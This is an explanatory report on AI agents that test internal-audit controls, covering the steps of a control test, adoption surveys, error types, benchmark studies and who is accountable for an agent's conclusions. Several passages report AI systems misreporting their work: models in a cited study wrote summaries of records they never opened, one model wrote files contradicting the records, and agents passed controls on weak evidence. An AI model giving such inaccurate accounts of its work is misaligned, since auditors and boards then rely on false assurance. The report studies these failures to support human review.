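# Who Reviews an AI Agent's Conclusion That a Control Works: Accountability and Review in Internal Audit

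## How controls are tested and what AI agents now do

Internal auditors examine how their organisation runs and report to its board. Much of their work concerns controls, which are procedures meant to prevent or detect errors or abuse, such as a second signature on a large payment or a manager's approval before an employee gets access to a system. The auditors gather evidence that people performed a control, then state whether it worked. AI agents, which are systems built on large language models that can pursue a task over many steps, have started to take over parts of this job. Some also draft the statement that the control is operating effectively, which a board may later rely on.

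### Internal audit, external audit and SOX testing

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, defines internal auditing in its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) as an independent, objective service that gives an organisation assurance and advice. Assurance here means a statement intended to raise people's confidence in how the organisation governs itself and handles risk. The chief audit executive heads the function and answers to the board. Internal auditors may be employees or outside contractors, and they can audit anything from payroll to workplace safety. They work for the organisation but are independent of the managers whose work they examine.

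External auditors work for a separate firm and give investors an opinion on a company's accounts. At many US public companies, they also give an opinion on the controls over financial reporting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates these firms, and its standard for the opinion on controls is *AS 2201*. The external auditor looks for material weaknesses, which are flaws serious enough that a material error in the accounts could reasonably get past the controls. An auditor who finds even one cannot give the opinion that the controls are effective.

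The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) requires a public company's management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and the auditing standard AS 2201 requires the external auditor to obtain a written statement that management has done so. The internal audit team often does the testing behind that statement. The external auditor may also use the team's work, after judging how competent and objective its members are. One test of a control can therefore support a report to the board, management's assessment and part of the external auditor's opinion.

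The rule sets differ in whom they bind:

- The IIA's standards apply to anyone who provides internal audit services. The IIA put them into effect on 9 January 2025, and the IIA expects every internal audit function to conform.
- The PCAOB's standards bind the external auditors of US public companies, and affect internal auditors only when an external auditor wants to use their work. Amendments to AS 2201 take effect on 15 December 2026, but they leave its paragraphs on testing alone.
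- The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) addressed the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) to the central technical teams of external audit firms. It leaves the choice of safeguards to professional judgement, and a law firm's commentary, RPC's *The risks and rewards of AI*, calls it non-prescriptive.

A factsheet that accompanies the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* lists audit committees and technology vendors among the other readers who may find the guidance useful, but it does not mention internal auditors. An internal audit team that follows the FRC or the PCAOB on how to test a control is using rules written for external auditors, though doing so may be sensible.

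### The steps of a control test

The company and all the numbers in this example are invented. The company pays its suppliers through a payables system, where a person with the wrong access could set up a false supplier and send it money. As a control, a manager must approve each request for access before an administrator grants it. Administrators granted access 400 times over the year.

To test this control, an auditor defines attributes, selects items, obtains evidence, tests each item, records exceptions and concludes. A supervisor then reviews the work, and someone with authority signs it.

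An attribute is one yes-or-no condition to check on a single item. The payables control has four:

- a written request for the access exists;
- the person who approved it had the authority to do so;
- the approval came before the grant;
- the access granted matches the access approved.

The auditor next selects 25 of the 400 grants. The IIA's standards advise auditors to make a sample as representative as possible, and to consider testing the whole population, which software makes easier. Either way, the list of grants has to be complete, because a grant missing from it won't be tested.

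Evidence for each item might consist of the request ticket, the manager's approval, the list of people entitled to approve, and the system's record of when access began. Under the IIA's standards, this information must be relevant, reliable and sufficient. It is more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly or from an independent source, corroborates it, or draws it from a well-governed system. It is sufficient if a prudent, informed and competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusion. AS 2201, an external audit standard, ranks the methods of testing in an order that also suits internal audit. From weakest evidence to strongest, they are asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents and repeating the control oneself. The PCAOB does not accept asking alone, so a payables manager's assurance that he always approves requests first would not be enough to support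 a pass.

Checking 25 grants on four attributes gives 100 attribute results. A grant that fails any attribute is an exception. If an administrator opened the access on Monday and the manager approved it on Wednesday, the third attribute fails, even if the delay was harmless. The auditor records the exception and investigates its cause and significance. One exception does not necessarily make the control ineffective. AS 2201 notes that a control can be effective without operating perfectly, since no system of controls gives absolute assurance.

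The auditor then concludes whether the control operated effectively, meaning that people performed it as designed, with the necessary competence, throughout the period. Whether the design makes sense is a separate question. If every employee were on the list of approvers, people could perform the control exactly as designed and it would still protect nothing. The conclusion covers all of the year's grants, although the auditor examined only 25, and it is a broader claim than any of the 100 results that support it.

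A control that passes produces no finding, because the IIA uses the word "finding" for a gap between what should happen and what does. For each potential finding, the standards require an auditor to assess significance and to work with management on the root cause where possible. This involves a manager who has good reason to object if the exception is mistaken, but who would have little reason to object to a mistaken pass. According to the PCAOB, an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works.

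Review and signature come last. The IIA's standards require internal auditors and the engagement supervisor, who oversees the audit, to review the documentation for accuracy, relevance and completeness. The chief audit executive must review and approve it. The documents, known as workpapers, normally carry the names of the people who did the work and those who reviewed it.

### What makes a system an agent

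The FRC defines an agentic system as software that can orchestrate and carry out several tasks towards a goal, with some autonomy over how to reach it and without step-by-step human instruction. The definition comes from external audit, but it applies unchanged to internal audit because it describes the software. A large language model usually acts as the orchestrator, interpreting the goal and proposing the next step. The other components are more ordinary: connectors that fetch data, calculators, fixed rules, and a workflow engine that controls which component runs when.

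AI agents differ from older tools in how they handle awkward items. Suppose the approval field is blank on the ticket for one of the 25 sampled grants.

A fixed script compares the date in the approval field with the date access was granted. If the approval field is blank, the script reports a failure or stops. A chatbot can interpret text, but it works only with what the auditor gives it. She might paste in the ticket, ask whether it shows an approval, and then decide where to look next. An agent can choose and take that next step itself. It might search the email archive, find a message from the manager that reads "fine by me, go ahead", dated the day before access was granted, and treat the message as the approval.

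That may well be right. It may also be that the manager was answering a different request.

The distinction between agents and scripts is less sharp than this comparison suggests. The FRC notes that when a system performs the same task every time, its designers may write the work programme themselves and leave the orchestrator only to manage its execution. More autonomy often brings more flexibility and may bring more risk. An agent for a yearly access test could follow a plan nearly as rigid as a script's and still interpret the evidence differently.

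In the payables example, the auditor gives the agent a description of the control, the period to cover and permission to read the relevant systems. The agent proposes the four attributes, and the auditor confirms them. A connector pulls the list of 400 grants, and an ordinary random-number routine picks 25. Language models are often poor at computation, so the FRC recommends handing such tasks to a tool. For each grant, the agent retrieves the ticket, the approval and the access record, compares them, and writes down a result for each attribute with a link to the evidence. It uses the email to resolve the blank field. It then reports 100 passes and no exceptions, and drafts a workpaper stating that the control operated effectively.

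The agent has so far produced a determination, which becomes a conclusion only when the audit function adopts it and takes responsibility for it. People can intervene at two points before then. The auditor's approval of the attributes while the agent was still working was oversight, and reading the finished workpaper would be review. The FRC's phrase "human in the loop" covers both, though they catch different problems. A reviewer who sees only the 100 passes may not notice that 97 rest on completed records and three on the agent's interpretation of one email. The agent took that email to show that the approver had the authority, that the approval came before the grant, and that the access granted matches the access approved.

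The same agent tests 200 controls over the year. It passes 180 and reports exceptions on 20. If every test were as large as the payables one, the 200 tests would produce 20,000 attribute results.

Commercial products already resemble the invented agent quite closely. Microsoft's *SOX Change Management Testing Agent* describes one that the company's own internal auditors have for changes to software. The auditors used to open tickets in several systems to check testing, approvals and timing relative to deployment, then record each attribute in a spreadsheet. The agent automates the evidence review and the documentation. Deloitte (2026) sells a tool that identifies attributes, evaluates supporting documents and company-produced data, and makes a first pass at identifying potential exceptions. Deloitte says this frees the human tester to focus on potential exceptions and conclusions. In the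 invented example, the tester would have 20 controls with something visibly wrong and 180 with nothing flagged, and a busy tester would probably open the 20 first.

Optro, which sells audit software and agents, recommends autonomous testing for controls with clear rules and plenty of documentary evidence, but says that controls requiring much judgement still need human ownership. The payables control appears to belong to the first group, but testing it can require judgement when a field is left blank.

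### How many audit teams use agents

Few do so routinely, on the available figures, and nearly all of those figures come from firms that sell something to auditors.

In December 2026, Optro published *Internal Audit's Evolution from Watchdog to Strategic Partner Reaches an AI Crossroads*, a survey of internal audit practitioners. It found that 8 percent of functions routinely use autonomous agents and 24 percent automate testing and sampling. Routine use of generative AI, the broader class of tools that produce text on request, rose from 25 percent in 2025 to 41 percent. Most often it is used for reports, with 66 percent using it to draft or summarise them.

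The survey had 211 respondents, of whom 145 answered the questions on AI, so 8 percent is about a dozen people. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 5 and 14 percent. This sample was not random, since Optro collected 87 of the responses on a single day, when its senior adviser invited the audience of a live session to take part. Optro's commercial interest does not obviously bias the figure upward, because the company presents agents as the profession's "next major opportunity", and a low figure supports that pitch at least as well as a high one.

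Larger published figures measure AI use more loosely. In August, Gartner (2026), a research firm that sells advice to audit leaders, published a webinar poll of 743 audit professionals. It found that 93 percent of audit leaders make some use of AI, 38 percent have a strategy for it, and 30 percent use it for audit testing. ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* describes the last category as testing or scripting code for audits. By that description, the 30 percent would include an auditor who asks a chatbot to write a database query, so the figure can't be read as a count of agents testing controls.

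In September, Gartner (2026) repeated the 93 and 38 percent figures, for a poll of 161 chief audit executives taken in May. The two releases probably report some of the same answers, and the second is not independent confirmation of the first. In the September release, only 15 percent of audit functions had put defined, organised uses of AI in place, while about half of respondents described individual, ad hoc use.

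KPMG (2026), which sells services in this area, says most SOX, internal control and internal audit functions are in the early stages of adopting AI. ITPro reports that KPMG has also tested AI in external audit, using 100 agents to review one large company's financial statements alongside the human team. Staff instructed the agents, supplied data from earlier audits, checked the work throughout and signed off the results. One accountant had to step in after an agent failed on a regulatory point. KPMG plans to extend the trial to 20 more companies.

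Individual teams have gone much further than the averages. The best-documented case is Reddit's, described in an Optro product announcement carried in Help Net Security's *Optro automates GRC workflows with auditable AI agents*. In its first three months with Optro's testing agent, Reddit's internal audit team automated 175 controls, more than 40 percent of its SOX scope, and cut testing time per control by an average of 60 percent. It has since extended the agent to over 75 percent of its SOX controls. These figures imply a scope of roughly 400 controls, with the agent now testing about 300 of them, 1.5 times as many as in the invented example.

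If the account is accurate, at least one public company already uses this arrangement at a working scale. But Optro's figures for Reddit measure only coverage or time saved, not the share of the agent's determinations that Reddit's auditors checked or the share they found wrong.

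## What an effectiveness conclusion contains and how agents get it wrong

Anyone counting an agent's errors must first establish what the agent claimed. "The control works" might refer to one email, one employee's access, a year of approvals, or a company's entire process for paying suppliers. An agent can be right about one email but wrong about a year of approvals, and an auditor would need different evidence to check each claim.

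### From one attribute to the whole engagement

The narrowest claim is about one attribute of one access grant, for example that approval came before access. If the ticket shows approval at 10:14 on 3 March and the system log shows access beginning at 15:40, the attribute passes. The agent has only matched a document to a rule, which a spreadsheet formula could also do.

Even a control this simple soon requires more than matching records. To check that the approver had authority, the agent looks up a name on the list of approvers, but the company may have changed the list since March. To check that the access granted matches the access approved, the agent may have to interpret an approval in which the manager wrote "same as Priya". Somebody then has to find out what access Priya had at the time and decide whether the manager knew. A workable test is whether two competent auditors with the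 same documents and the same rule could reasonably disagree. If they could, the result contains a judgement, even if the agent records it as a plain pass.

Combining four attribute results into a result for the whole grant is mechanical, but the auditor also has to know that the documents all concern the same grant. If the "fine by me, go ahead" email answered a different request, three of that grant's four attributes lose their support.

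The claim about the control covers all 400 grants, but only 25 were sampled. A sample can miss exceptions by chance. If administrators opened access without prior approval 20 times in the year, a random sample of 25 would include none of those cases about 27 percent of the time. Extending the sample results to all 400 grants also requires judgement about what an exception means. One late approval might be a slip in a holiday week, or it might be the only sampled case from an administrator who always opens access first. The claim can also be false even if all 100 attribute results are correct, for instance because the list of 400 omits 30 grants that an administrator made in a bulk upload.

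The auditor assesses severity only if the control fails, by asking what could get past it, how likely that is, and how large the damage could be. An employee who got payables access two days early could perhaps have set up a false supplier, but whether money could have left the company depends on who else has to approve a payment. The auditor can't tell that from the 25 tickets. The fact that nobody stole anything doesn't reduce the severity much, because severity depends on what the gap would allow.

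The broadest claim is about the engagement, the audit as a whole, which here might cover everything between a supplier's invoice and its payment. In an example from the FRC, an auditor prompts a tool to compare the design of several controls with set criteria, one at a time, and then to combine the results into an evaluation of the whole control environment. The prompt does not mention weaknesses the controls share or dependencies between them, so the overall evaluation may be too favourable.

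Ratings of operating effectiveness can mislead in the same way. Suppose three payables controls pass: the approval of access, the second signature on large payments, and the check on changes to suppliers' bank details. All three rely on the same list of authorised approvers, and an administrator who can edit that list could defeat them all by adding a name. The FRC classes its example as a badly specified task. A tool that followed the same instructions and rated each control correctly would still miss the problem.

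### Output, evidence and conclusion

The ticket, the email and the access log are evidence. "Attribute 3: pass" is an output, the agent's claim about that evidence. Neither is yet a conclusion, but evidence, outputs and conclusions are easy to confuse in a finished workpaper because an agent writes its outputs in the same prose that auditors use for conclusions.

Nobody could check whether the agent's workpaper was right without the ticket, the email and the log. With those records, the team could test the control even if the workpaper were lost.

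The FRC accepts that external auditors may rely on a tool's output as audit evidence, so output and evidence are not always separate. Auditors must then evaluate the quantity and quality of the evidence they have obtained, not only its reliability. The same reasoning suits internal audit. If an agent has read only one ambiguous email, its conclusion rests on that email alone, however reliable the agent is.

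People can also misuse an output that contains no error. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool checks contracts for leases and summarises the relevant sections. The auditor takes this for a complete summary of the contracts and never looks for other obligations. In another, the auditor treats the output of a risk assessment tool as a conclusion, when the firm meant it to inform the auditor's own judgement. A reader could make a similar mistake with the payables test. The agent tested whether managers approved new access, but the reader could take "access control effective" to mean that everyone who has access should have it. The test did not cover employees who changed jobs in June and kept their old access.

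### False passes and false exceptions

A false pass is a conclusion that a control is effective when the evidence does not support it. A false exception is a reported failure of a control that worked. Both errors also occur on single attributes and items, and many begin there.

An agent can have a high accuracy rate and still pass many controls that it should have stopped. The invented agent passed 180 controls and reported 20 exceptions. Suppose the evidence doesn't support a pass for 30 of those 200 controls, and the agent catches 18 of them. Its other two exceptions are false. The agent is right about 186 controls, so its vendor could fairly advertise 93 percent accuracy. Yet it passed 12 of the 30 controls that it should have stopped, or 40 percent, and about 7 percent of its 180 passes are wrong. A team can't learn either of these error rates without rechecking some of the passes.

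A pass is false if the evidence falls short, regardless of what people actually did, whereas an exception is false if the control worked, whatever the evidence. This difference matters in the first of three hard cases.

A manager might approve an access request in a meeting, and an administrator might open the access that afternoon, without anyone writing anything down. Riveron, a consultancy that sells AI-assisted internal audit, distinguishes missing support from a true exception, noting that a review may have happened in a meeting without formal documentation.

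If the agent reports a failure, the exception is false, because the manager did approve. If it passes the grant on the manager's word, the evidence does not support the pass. The accurate conclusion is that the evidence does not show whether the control operated, and an agent can report this only if its designers allow a result other than pass or fail.

The auditor can look for other evidence of approval, such as meeting notes or a message the administrator sent afterwards. If she finds none, she can't count the grant as a pass. She should also reread the control's description. If company policy requires written approval, the missing record is itself a failure, whatever the manager remembers. If policy accepts spoken approval, the control has a design weakness, because nobody can later tell an approved grant from an unapproved one.

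The ticket shows that a payables supervisor approved the request, but only managers are on the list of authorized approvers, so the attribute fails. A manager's approval the following week does not fix this, because a valid approval has to come before the grant. If the supervisor says she was standing in for a manager on leave, the auditor needs to know who delegated the authority, whether they were allowed to, and whether the delegation covered the date she approved the request.

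An agent may accept a document because it comes from someone senior and concerns the right subject. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of bookkeeping tasks, reports a similar error. The model Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released a restricted balance of $15,000. Models repeatedly retrieved the right documents but then applied the wrong basis, source or authorisation logic.

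**A manager can sign a review without performing it.** Each quarter, a manager must go through the list of people with payables access and sign it. The agent finds four lists, each with a signature dated at the end of a quarter. But the file properties show that the manager signed all four on one afternoon in December, and the last three lists include an employee who left in March. The signatures are evidence only that he signed. Unlike in the meeting case, where only the record was missing, the control itself did not operate.

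An agent that checks for a list, a signature and a date will pass this control, and so might a human tester who checks the same three attributes. To catch the problem, someone has to repeat part of the review, for instance by comparing each list with the record of leavers. An agent could probably do that well if someone had included it as an attribute to test.

### The FRC's five kinds of deficient output

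The FRC sorts deficiencies in a language model's output into five categories. These categories and the FRC's definition of an agentic system both apply to internal audit unchanged. The payables examples below are invented.

| Deficiency | What the FRC means by it | An instance in the payables test |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model fabricates information | The workpaper cites an approval email that does not exist |
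| Omission | The output lacks information it should include | The workpaper leaves out that the agent could not open three of the 25 tickets |
| Distortion | The output misrepresents the meaning, emphasis or implications of information | The manager wrote "fine by me if finance agrees", and the agent records an approval |
| Faulty reasoning | The output contains unsupported or illogical arguments or conclusions | Nobody objected to the access, so the agent infers that somebody approved it |
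| Inconsistency | The output contradicts itself or an earlier output without justification | The agent accepts an email as approval for one grant and rejects a similar email for another |

A reviewer can catch a link to a nonexistent email by clicking on it, but an omission is harder to catch because the workpaper reads just as well without the missing sentence. The FRC attributes all five errors partly to the limits of language models, including how much text a model can consider at once. An agent that searches a year of email for one approval may find it but lose track of the later message that withdrew it.

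There is some evidence that agents write up records they have not read. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave ten models folders of invented public-service records, such as budgets and staffing tables. When told to write a short file summarising the files, the models produced something in 86 percent of runs but opened the records in only 50 percent. Most of the models were small or fairly old, and a model could arguably satisfy that instruction by listing the file names.

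A more active model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made a different mistake. Kozachek and Srivastava told it to look at the files and see what needed doing. It took up an unresolved problem in 87 percent of its 60 runs, far more often than the other models did, but in 35 percent of its runs it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

### How errors grow as components combine

The FRC describes three ways in which combining components can produce a deficient output.

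The first is amplification, in which a small error in one component grows as later components process it. In the payables test, the agent decides that an informal email counts as approval for one doubtful grant. If it saves that decision as a rule, it may apply the rule to every blank approval field in the other 199 controls.

Information can also become distorted when every component works as it should. Suppose the manager's email had said "fine by me, as long as she can only view invoices". One component extracts "manager approves, view only", the next shortens this to "manager approved", and the workpaper records "approval obtained". Each version is a fair summary of the one before. But the administrator had given the employee the right to change suppliers' bank details, and the workpaper no longer contains the condition that would have made the grant an exception.

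Interface errors occur when components fail to communicate as intended, such as when they interpret the same content differently. For example, a ticketing system might write an approval date of 3 April as 03/04, and the component that compares dates might read it as 4 March. If access began on 20 March, the late approval would appear to have come before access.

The FRC warns that the orchestrator, the component that directs the others, may repeatedly compress the original instructions to save space, until the goal drifts. For example, "Check that a manager approved before access began" could shrink to "check for manager approval", and every late approval would then pass.

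The more steps an agent takes, the more chances it has to make an error. *Evaluating Accounting Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models do well on basic calculations, but that their accuracy drops noticeably as chains of reasoning lengthen and early errors compound. Producing more results also makes an error more likely. If an agent gets each attribute right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 37 percent chance of getting all 100 payables results right. Real errors probably cluster, since an agent that misreads one email is likely to misread others like it. In that case, more than 37 percent of such tests would be free of errors, but a few would contain many.

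### Why testing every item does not settle the matter

An agent could test all 400 grants instead of a sample. This would remove one source of error, because the test would include all 20 late approvals, which a sample of 25 might miss by chance.

However, the evidence on each grant may be weaker. The FRC notes that AI procedures can produce results about an entire population but may provide less conclusive evidence about each item than traditional work. It adds that it may be impossible to compare their persuasiveness numerically, which leaves the comparison to professional judgement. The FRC is discussing detailed tests of the figures in an external audit, but the point applies equally to controls.

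An agent testing 400 access grants would probably compare the time of each approval with the time of access, and the approver's name with the list of approvers. This would catch late approvals but miss those a manager clicked through without reading, because their fields look the same as any other approval's. An auditor who takes 25 grants, asks the manager about each and checks whether he ever questioned a request has some chance of noticing. Testing more items reduces sampling error but not errors in the agent's method, such as misreading the date format, which would affect all 400 tests.

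Testing more items also produces more false exceptions. An agent that wrongly flags 2 percent of sound grants would produce about eight false exceptions in a test of 400, but usually none in a sample of 25. Somebody has to clear each one with the payables manager.

The FRC argues that it may be reasonable to accept weaker evidence, with more errors in a procedure's output, if the procedure could reduce the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion by much more than the alternatives. The overall risk must still end up lower despite those errors. A payables team could reasonably compare fields for all 400 grants and examine a smaller sample in depth.

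### What researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have published an independent false-pass rate for AI agents that test controls. To measure one, researchers would need to test an agent on controls they already knew to be working or failing, including some that failed in subtle ways, and count how many of the failing controls it passed.

Published benchmarks test related audit tasks rather than conclusions about whether a control works. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, introduced a benchmark for checking transaction data against the financial statements of S&P 500 companies.

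In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report the closest thing to a false-pass rate. They generated 710 bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents for fictional businesses, and gave them to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. For 480 bundles, each model had to write journal entries, cite the supporting documents and produce a balance sheet. The best model got about 46 percent of the balance sheets exactly right.

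The other 230 bundles contained a planted contradiction, such as an invoice with a mismatched total. The correct response was to flag the problem and produce no balance sheet. The models detected a problem in 1,110 of 1,380 attempts and missed it in the other 270, or about 20 percent. This miss rate could be too high or too low for a control test today. Stronger models now exist, but the models in the study were told to report any inconsistency, and they worked from clean text, while real audit evidence is messier.

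Correct answers often came with the wrong evidence. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, cited the wrong documents in 52 percent of the entries where it had the right accounts and amount. Stronger instructions about citation lowered this share by 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26. The model's main difficulty was choosing among similar documents. An audit agent with the same weakness could pass a grant correctly but link to someone else's ticket, and an auditor would then be unable to repeat the test.

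Tumpati and colleagues also tried a correction step, in which a program recalculated the balance sheet from the model's own entries and reported any differences. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 points for three models. But the same models identified contradictions in 3, 4 and 12 fewer of the 23 contradictory bundles, which are drops of 13, 17 and 52 points. With so few bundles, the two smaller drops could easily be noise. The researchers attribute the drops to the list of differences, which they say pushes a model to reconcile the figures when it should be questioning the documents. An audit tool that keeps sending an agent back until every attribute has support could have the same effect.

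Benchek and colleagues tested nine leading models on 160 month-end accounting tasks in ten fictional companies, running each model eight times on each task. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4 percent of the grading criteria. No model got more than 21.5 percent of the tasks fully right at least once, and none got more than 2.6 percent fully right all eight times. If audit agents are equally inconsistent, one could pass a control in one run and report an exception from the same evidence in another.

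These scores probably understate how well the models handle ordinary accounting. Mercor and Ramp, the companies behind the benchmark, chose tasks because earlier models had scored poorly on them. They also left out audit work.

One of their worked examples closely resembles a false pass. The model Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile a ledger of costs advanced to clients with the company's accounts. Both balances were zero, so it reported that they agreed and that the accounts needed no adjustment. It missed $23,500 of legal fees that the company had recorded in the wrong account. It had retrieved the relevant bills but never opened the document explaining how to treat them.

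In several benchmarks, the strongest agents fail mostly because of misreading, faulty reasoning or poor judgement. In a sample of 74 failures by the three best models, Benchek and colleagues attributed 59 to 79 percent of each model's failures to reasoning and none to tool use. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, attributes 85 percent of the erroneous attempts by Claude and GPT agents to misreading or poor professional judgement. Another 13 percent came from errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet, compared with 47 percent for weaker models. The stronger agents made far fewer building errors than the weaker ones, but no fewer errors of reading or judgement.

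Results from a small set of audit tasks in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) fit this pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.3 percent and GPT-5.5 averaged 85.0 percent on 12 standard tasks. The models could often find mechanical evidence, such as a breach of a trading limit, but were easier to mislead about what claims the evidence supported. If the same holds for control testing, better models will become reliable at matching dates and names first, and will still make mistakes about what an email authorises.

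Benchmark results differ on how much the software around the model affects accuracy. In *Herculean*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 67 cases of checking figures in US company filings. Agents that used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored from 15.92 to 46.77 percent, depending on the software framework. Benchek and colleagues compared two such frameworks and found an average difference of only 1.2 points. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, an audit team can't safely infer a product's accuracy from which model it uses.

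The fullest public account of KPMG's 2026 trial is a Financial Times report that appeared in The Irish Times as *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026). The audited company was in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized UK companies, and KPMG did not rely on the experiment in the real audit. The agents gathered and analysed data and drafted conclusions. A person had to step in on a regulatory point because an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents.

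KPMG's UK head of audit, Cath Burnet, said the agents went much deeper than the regular team in several cases and sometimes asked better questions. KPMG hopes to sell such audits, and The Irish Times gives no error rate to check her view against. Two teams working on the same accounts could have produced a useful count of where they disagreed and which was right. That count would still have described agents with human help, because staff challenged the agents' conclusions before finalising the opinion. Burnet also said the system recorded the agents' interactions with documents down to individual characters. An auditor could use such a record to see which emails an agent had read, but not whether it had understood them.

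Vendors of control-testing agents, including Optro, have not filled the gap. Riveron suggests audit teams look beyond hours saved to shorter testing cycles, faster escalation of issues, workpapers that are easier to review, and more capacity for follow-up. None of these measures would change if the agent passed a control that had failed. Riveron says its own professionals review every test result before it goes into a workpaper, so it should be able to count how many they overturn.

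## Who is accountable for a conclusion an agent produced

Suppose the invented company's audit committee reads in January that the payables access control operated effectively. In June, somebody discovers that the email reading "fine by me, go ahead" answered a different request, and that the agent accepted similar emails in its tests of several other controls. The agent made the mistake, but the committee will want a person to explain it, correct the report and decide which other passes to recheck. Several people contributed to the result, and it isn't obvious which of them should do this.

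### What accountability means

A person is accountable for a conclusion if others are entitled to make her explain it, correct it if it is wrong, and accept consequences if she can't justify it. The consequences might be a difficult meeting, a lost bonus or a lost job.

Being accountable for a conclusion is different from causing an error in it. The agent caused this one by misreading a vague email from the payables manager. The manager contributed to the error, as did whoever at the vendor wrote the agent's instructions for blank approval fields, but that doesn't oblige either of them to justify the audit report to the committee.

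Accountability is also different from performing the task. The tester started the agent, and the agent compared the documents. The chief audit executive may never have seen a ticket, but she has to defend the report.

Legal liability means a court or regulator can make someone pay or punish them. If nobody exploited the unapproved access, probably nobody is liable, but the report is still wrong and someone has to correct it.

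Accountability also differs from blame. A chief audit executive who took the job in May would have to answer in June for the January report, even though she had no part in it and nobody could reasonably blame her for it. Much of the philosophical argument about AI and responsibility concerns blame, so it has less force against accountability in the sense used here.

The IIA uses both "responsibility" and "accountability" for the chief audit executive's position, and its glossary defines neither.

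### Who answers for what

The numbered standards in this table are the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards*. The IIA's "board" can be an audit committee.

| Person or firm | What they answer for | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tester who ran the agent | Documenting the work so that a competent person could repeat it, and reviewing that documentation | Standard 14.6 |
| Engagement supervisor | Confirming that workpapers "adequately support findings, conclusions, and recommendations" | Standard 12.3 |
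| Chief audit executive | The conclusions, the supervision behind them and the final report | Standards 11.3, 12.3 and 15.1 |
| Chief executive and chief financial officer | Certifying the company's own evaluation of its controls | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 302 |
| Audit committee | Approving internal audit's budget, and agreeing which errors in a report are significant | Standards 10.1 and 11.4 |
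| Co-sourcing firm | The part of the audit work it has contracted to do | The IIA's standards and the contract |
| Software vendor | What it promised about the product | The contract |

The chief audit executive can delegate nearly all of the work but keeps final responsibility for it. Under Standard 12.3, others may supervise, but "the chief audit executive retains ultimate responsibility". Standard 11.3 applies the same rule to the approval of final reports. The guidance to Standard 12.3 also makes the executive responsible for significant professional judgements during an engagement, whether the internal audit function or another provider did the work. An agent is neither staff nor a provider in the ordinary sense, but it would be odd if the executive were responsible when a contractor misread an email and not when an agent made the same mistake.

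Standard 14.5 requires an engagement conclusion, which covers the whole audit, to summarise "the internal auditors' professional judgment", so an agent's output can't be that conclusion unless an auditor adopts it. A conclusion that a single control works is instead subject to the duties on documentation and supervision.

The IIA's standards apply to a co-sourcing firm, an outside firm that does part of the internal audit work, as they do to employees. If the firm's staff run their own agent on the payables control, the firm answers to the chief audit executive, and she answers to the board. Standard 9.5 has a similar rule for when internal audit relies on another assurance provider, such as the compliance department. The chief audit executive must document why she relied on the provider's work and is "still responsible for the conclusions".

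Of all the parties, the vendor has the widest gap between the harm it can cause and its accountability for that harm. The FRC notes that an AI system's designers may write the model's prompts, and that badly written prompts can make the output deficient. A single bad prompt could therefore produce false passes at every customer. A vendor arguably counts as an external service provider under the IIA's glossary, which includes outside suppliers of tools, but that would not relieve the chief audit executive of any responsibility. The vendor must deliver what its contract with the company promises, but it does not have to explain to the board why a particular control passed.

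Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they are responsible for internal controls, have evaluated them and have reported their conclusions. Those conclusions may rest partly on agent-tested controls that neither officer has looked at. Under section 906, officers are criminally liable only if they certify a report knowing that it doesn't meet the Act's requirements. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and ten years in prison, or $5 million and twenty years if the officer acted wilfully. Officers who relied on a false pass in good faith would still have to answer for the company's assessment, but they would not have committed that crime.

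KPMG's *Board oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) says that management and the board remain responsible for an agent's decisions. That works for an agent that pays suppliers and for management's own SOX assessment, but not for internal audit's report on payables. If the managers under audit answered for the auditors' agent, they would have grounds to control it, and internal audit would lose the independence that makes its report useful.

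### The argument that the signer is accountable

People who hold that the signer must answer for an agent's result usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Professional standards assign conclusions to people.
2. Nobody can discipline an agent or put it under oath.
3. The person who signs has the authority and the information to reject the result.
4. Therefore the person who signs is accountable.

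The IIA's standards support the first premise. The second is also hard to dispute, because a company can switch an agent off or change its instructions, but the agent has no licence, salary or reputation to lose. Uniqus Consultech's *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a consultancy paper with contributions from the head of internal audit at the software company Snowflake, states, "Agents cannot be accountable", and calls for a named owner for each agent. The paper is about agents that management uses in its own controls, but the same reasoning applies to agents that test controls.

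The FRC, which regulates external audit in the UK, states in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) that "the human auditor is always accountable". A statement in PQ Magazine's *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI* says the accountable parties are the audit firms and the Responsible Individuals, the people authorised to sign audit opinions for them. Internal audit has no such licensed signatory, and the chief audit executive is the nearest equivalent. The FRC was restating an existing rule and, according to GRC Report's *FRC Sets Guardrails for AI in Audit While Keeping Responsibility Firmly Human*, was not responding to failures it had found. The rule doesn't establish that a signer can always reject a bad result.

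Signers differ in whether they can answer for an agent's conclusion. The supervisor of the payables test has the authority, since she can send the workpaper back. She also has access to the information, because every result links to its evidence, but she won't learn that three of the passes depend on one ambiguous email unless she opens the right link.

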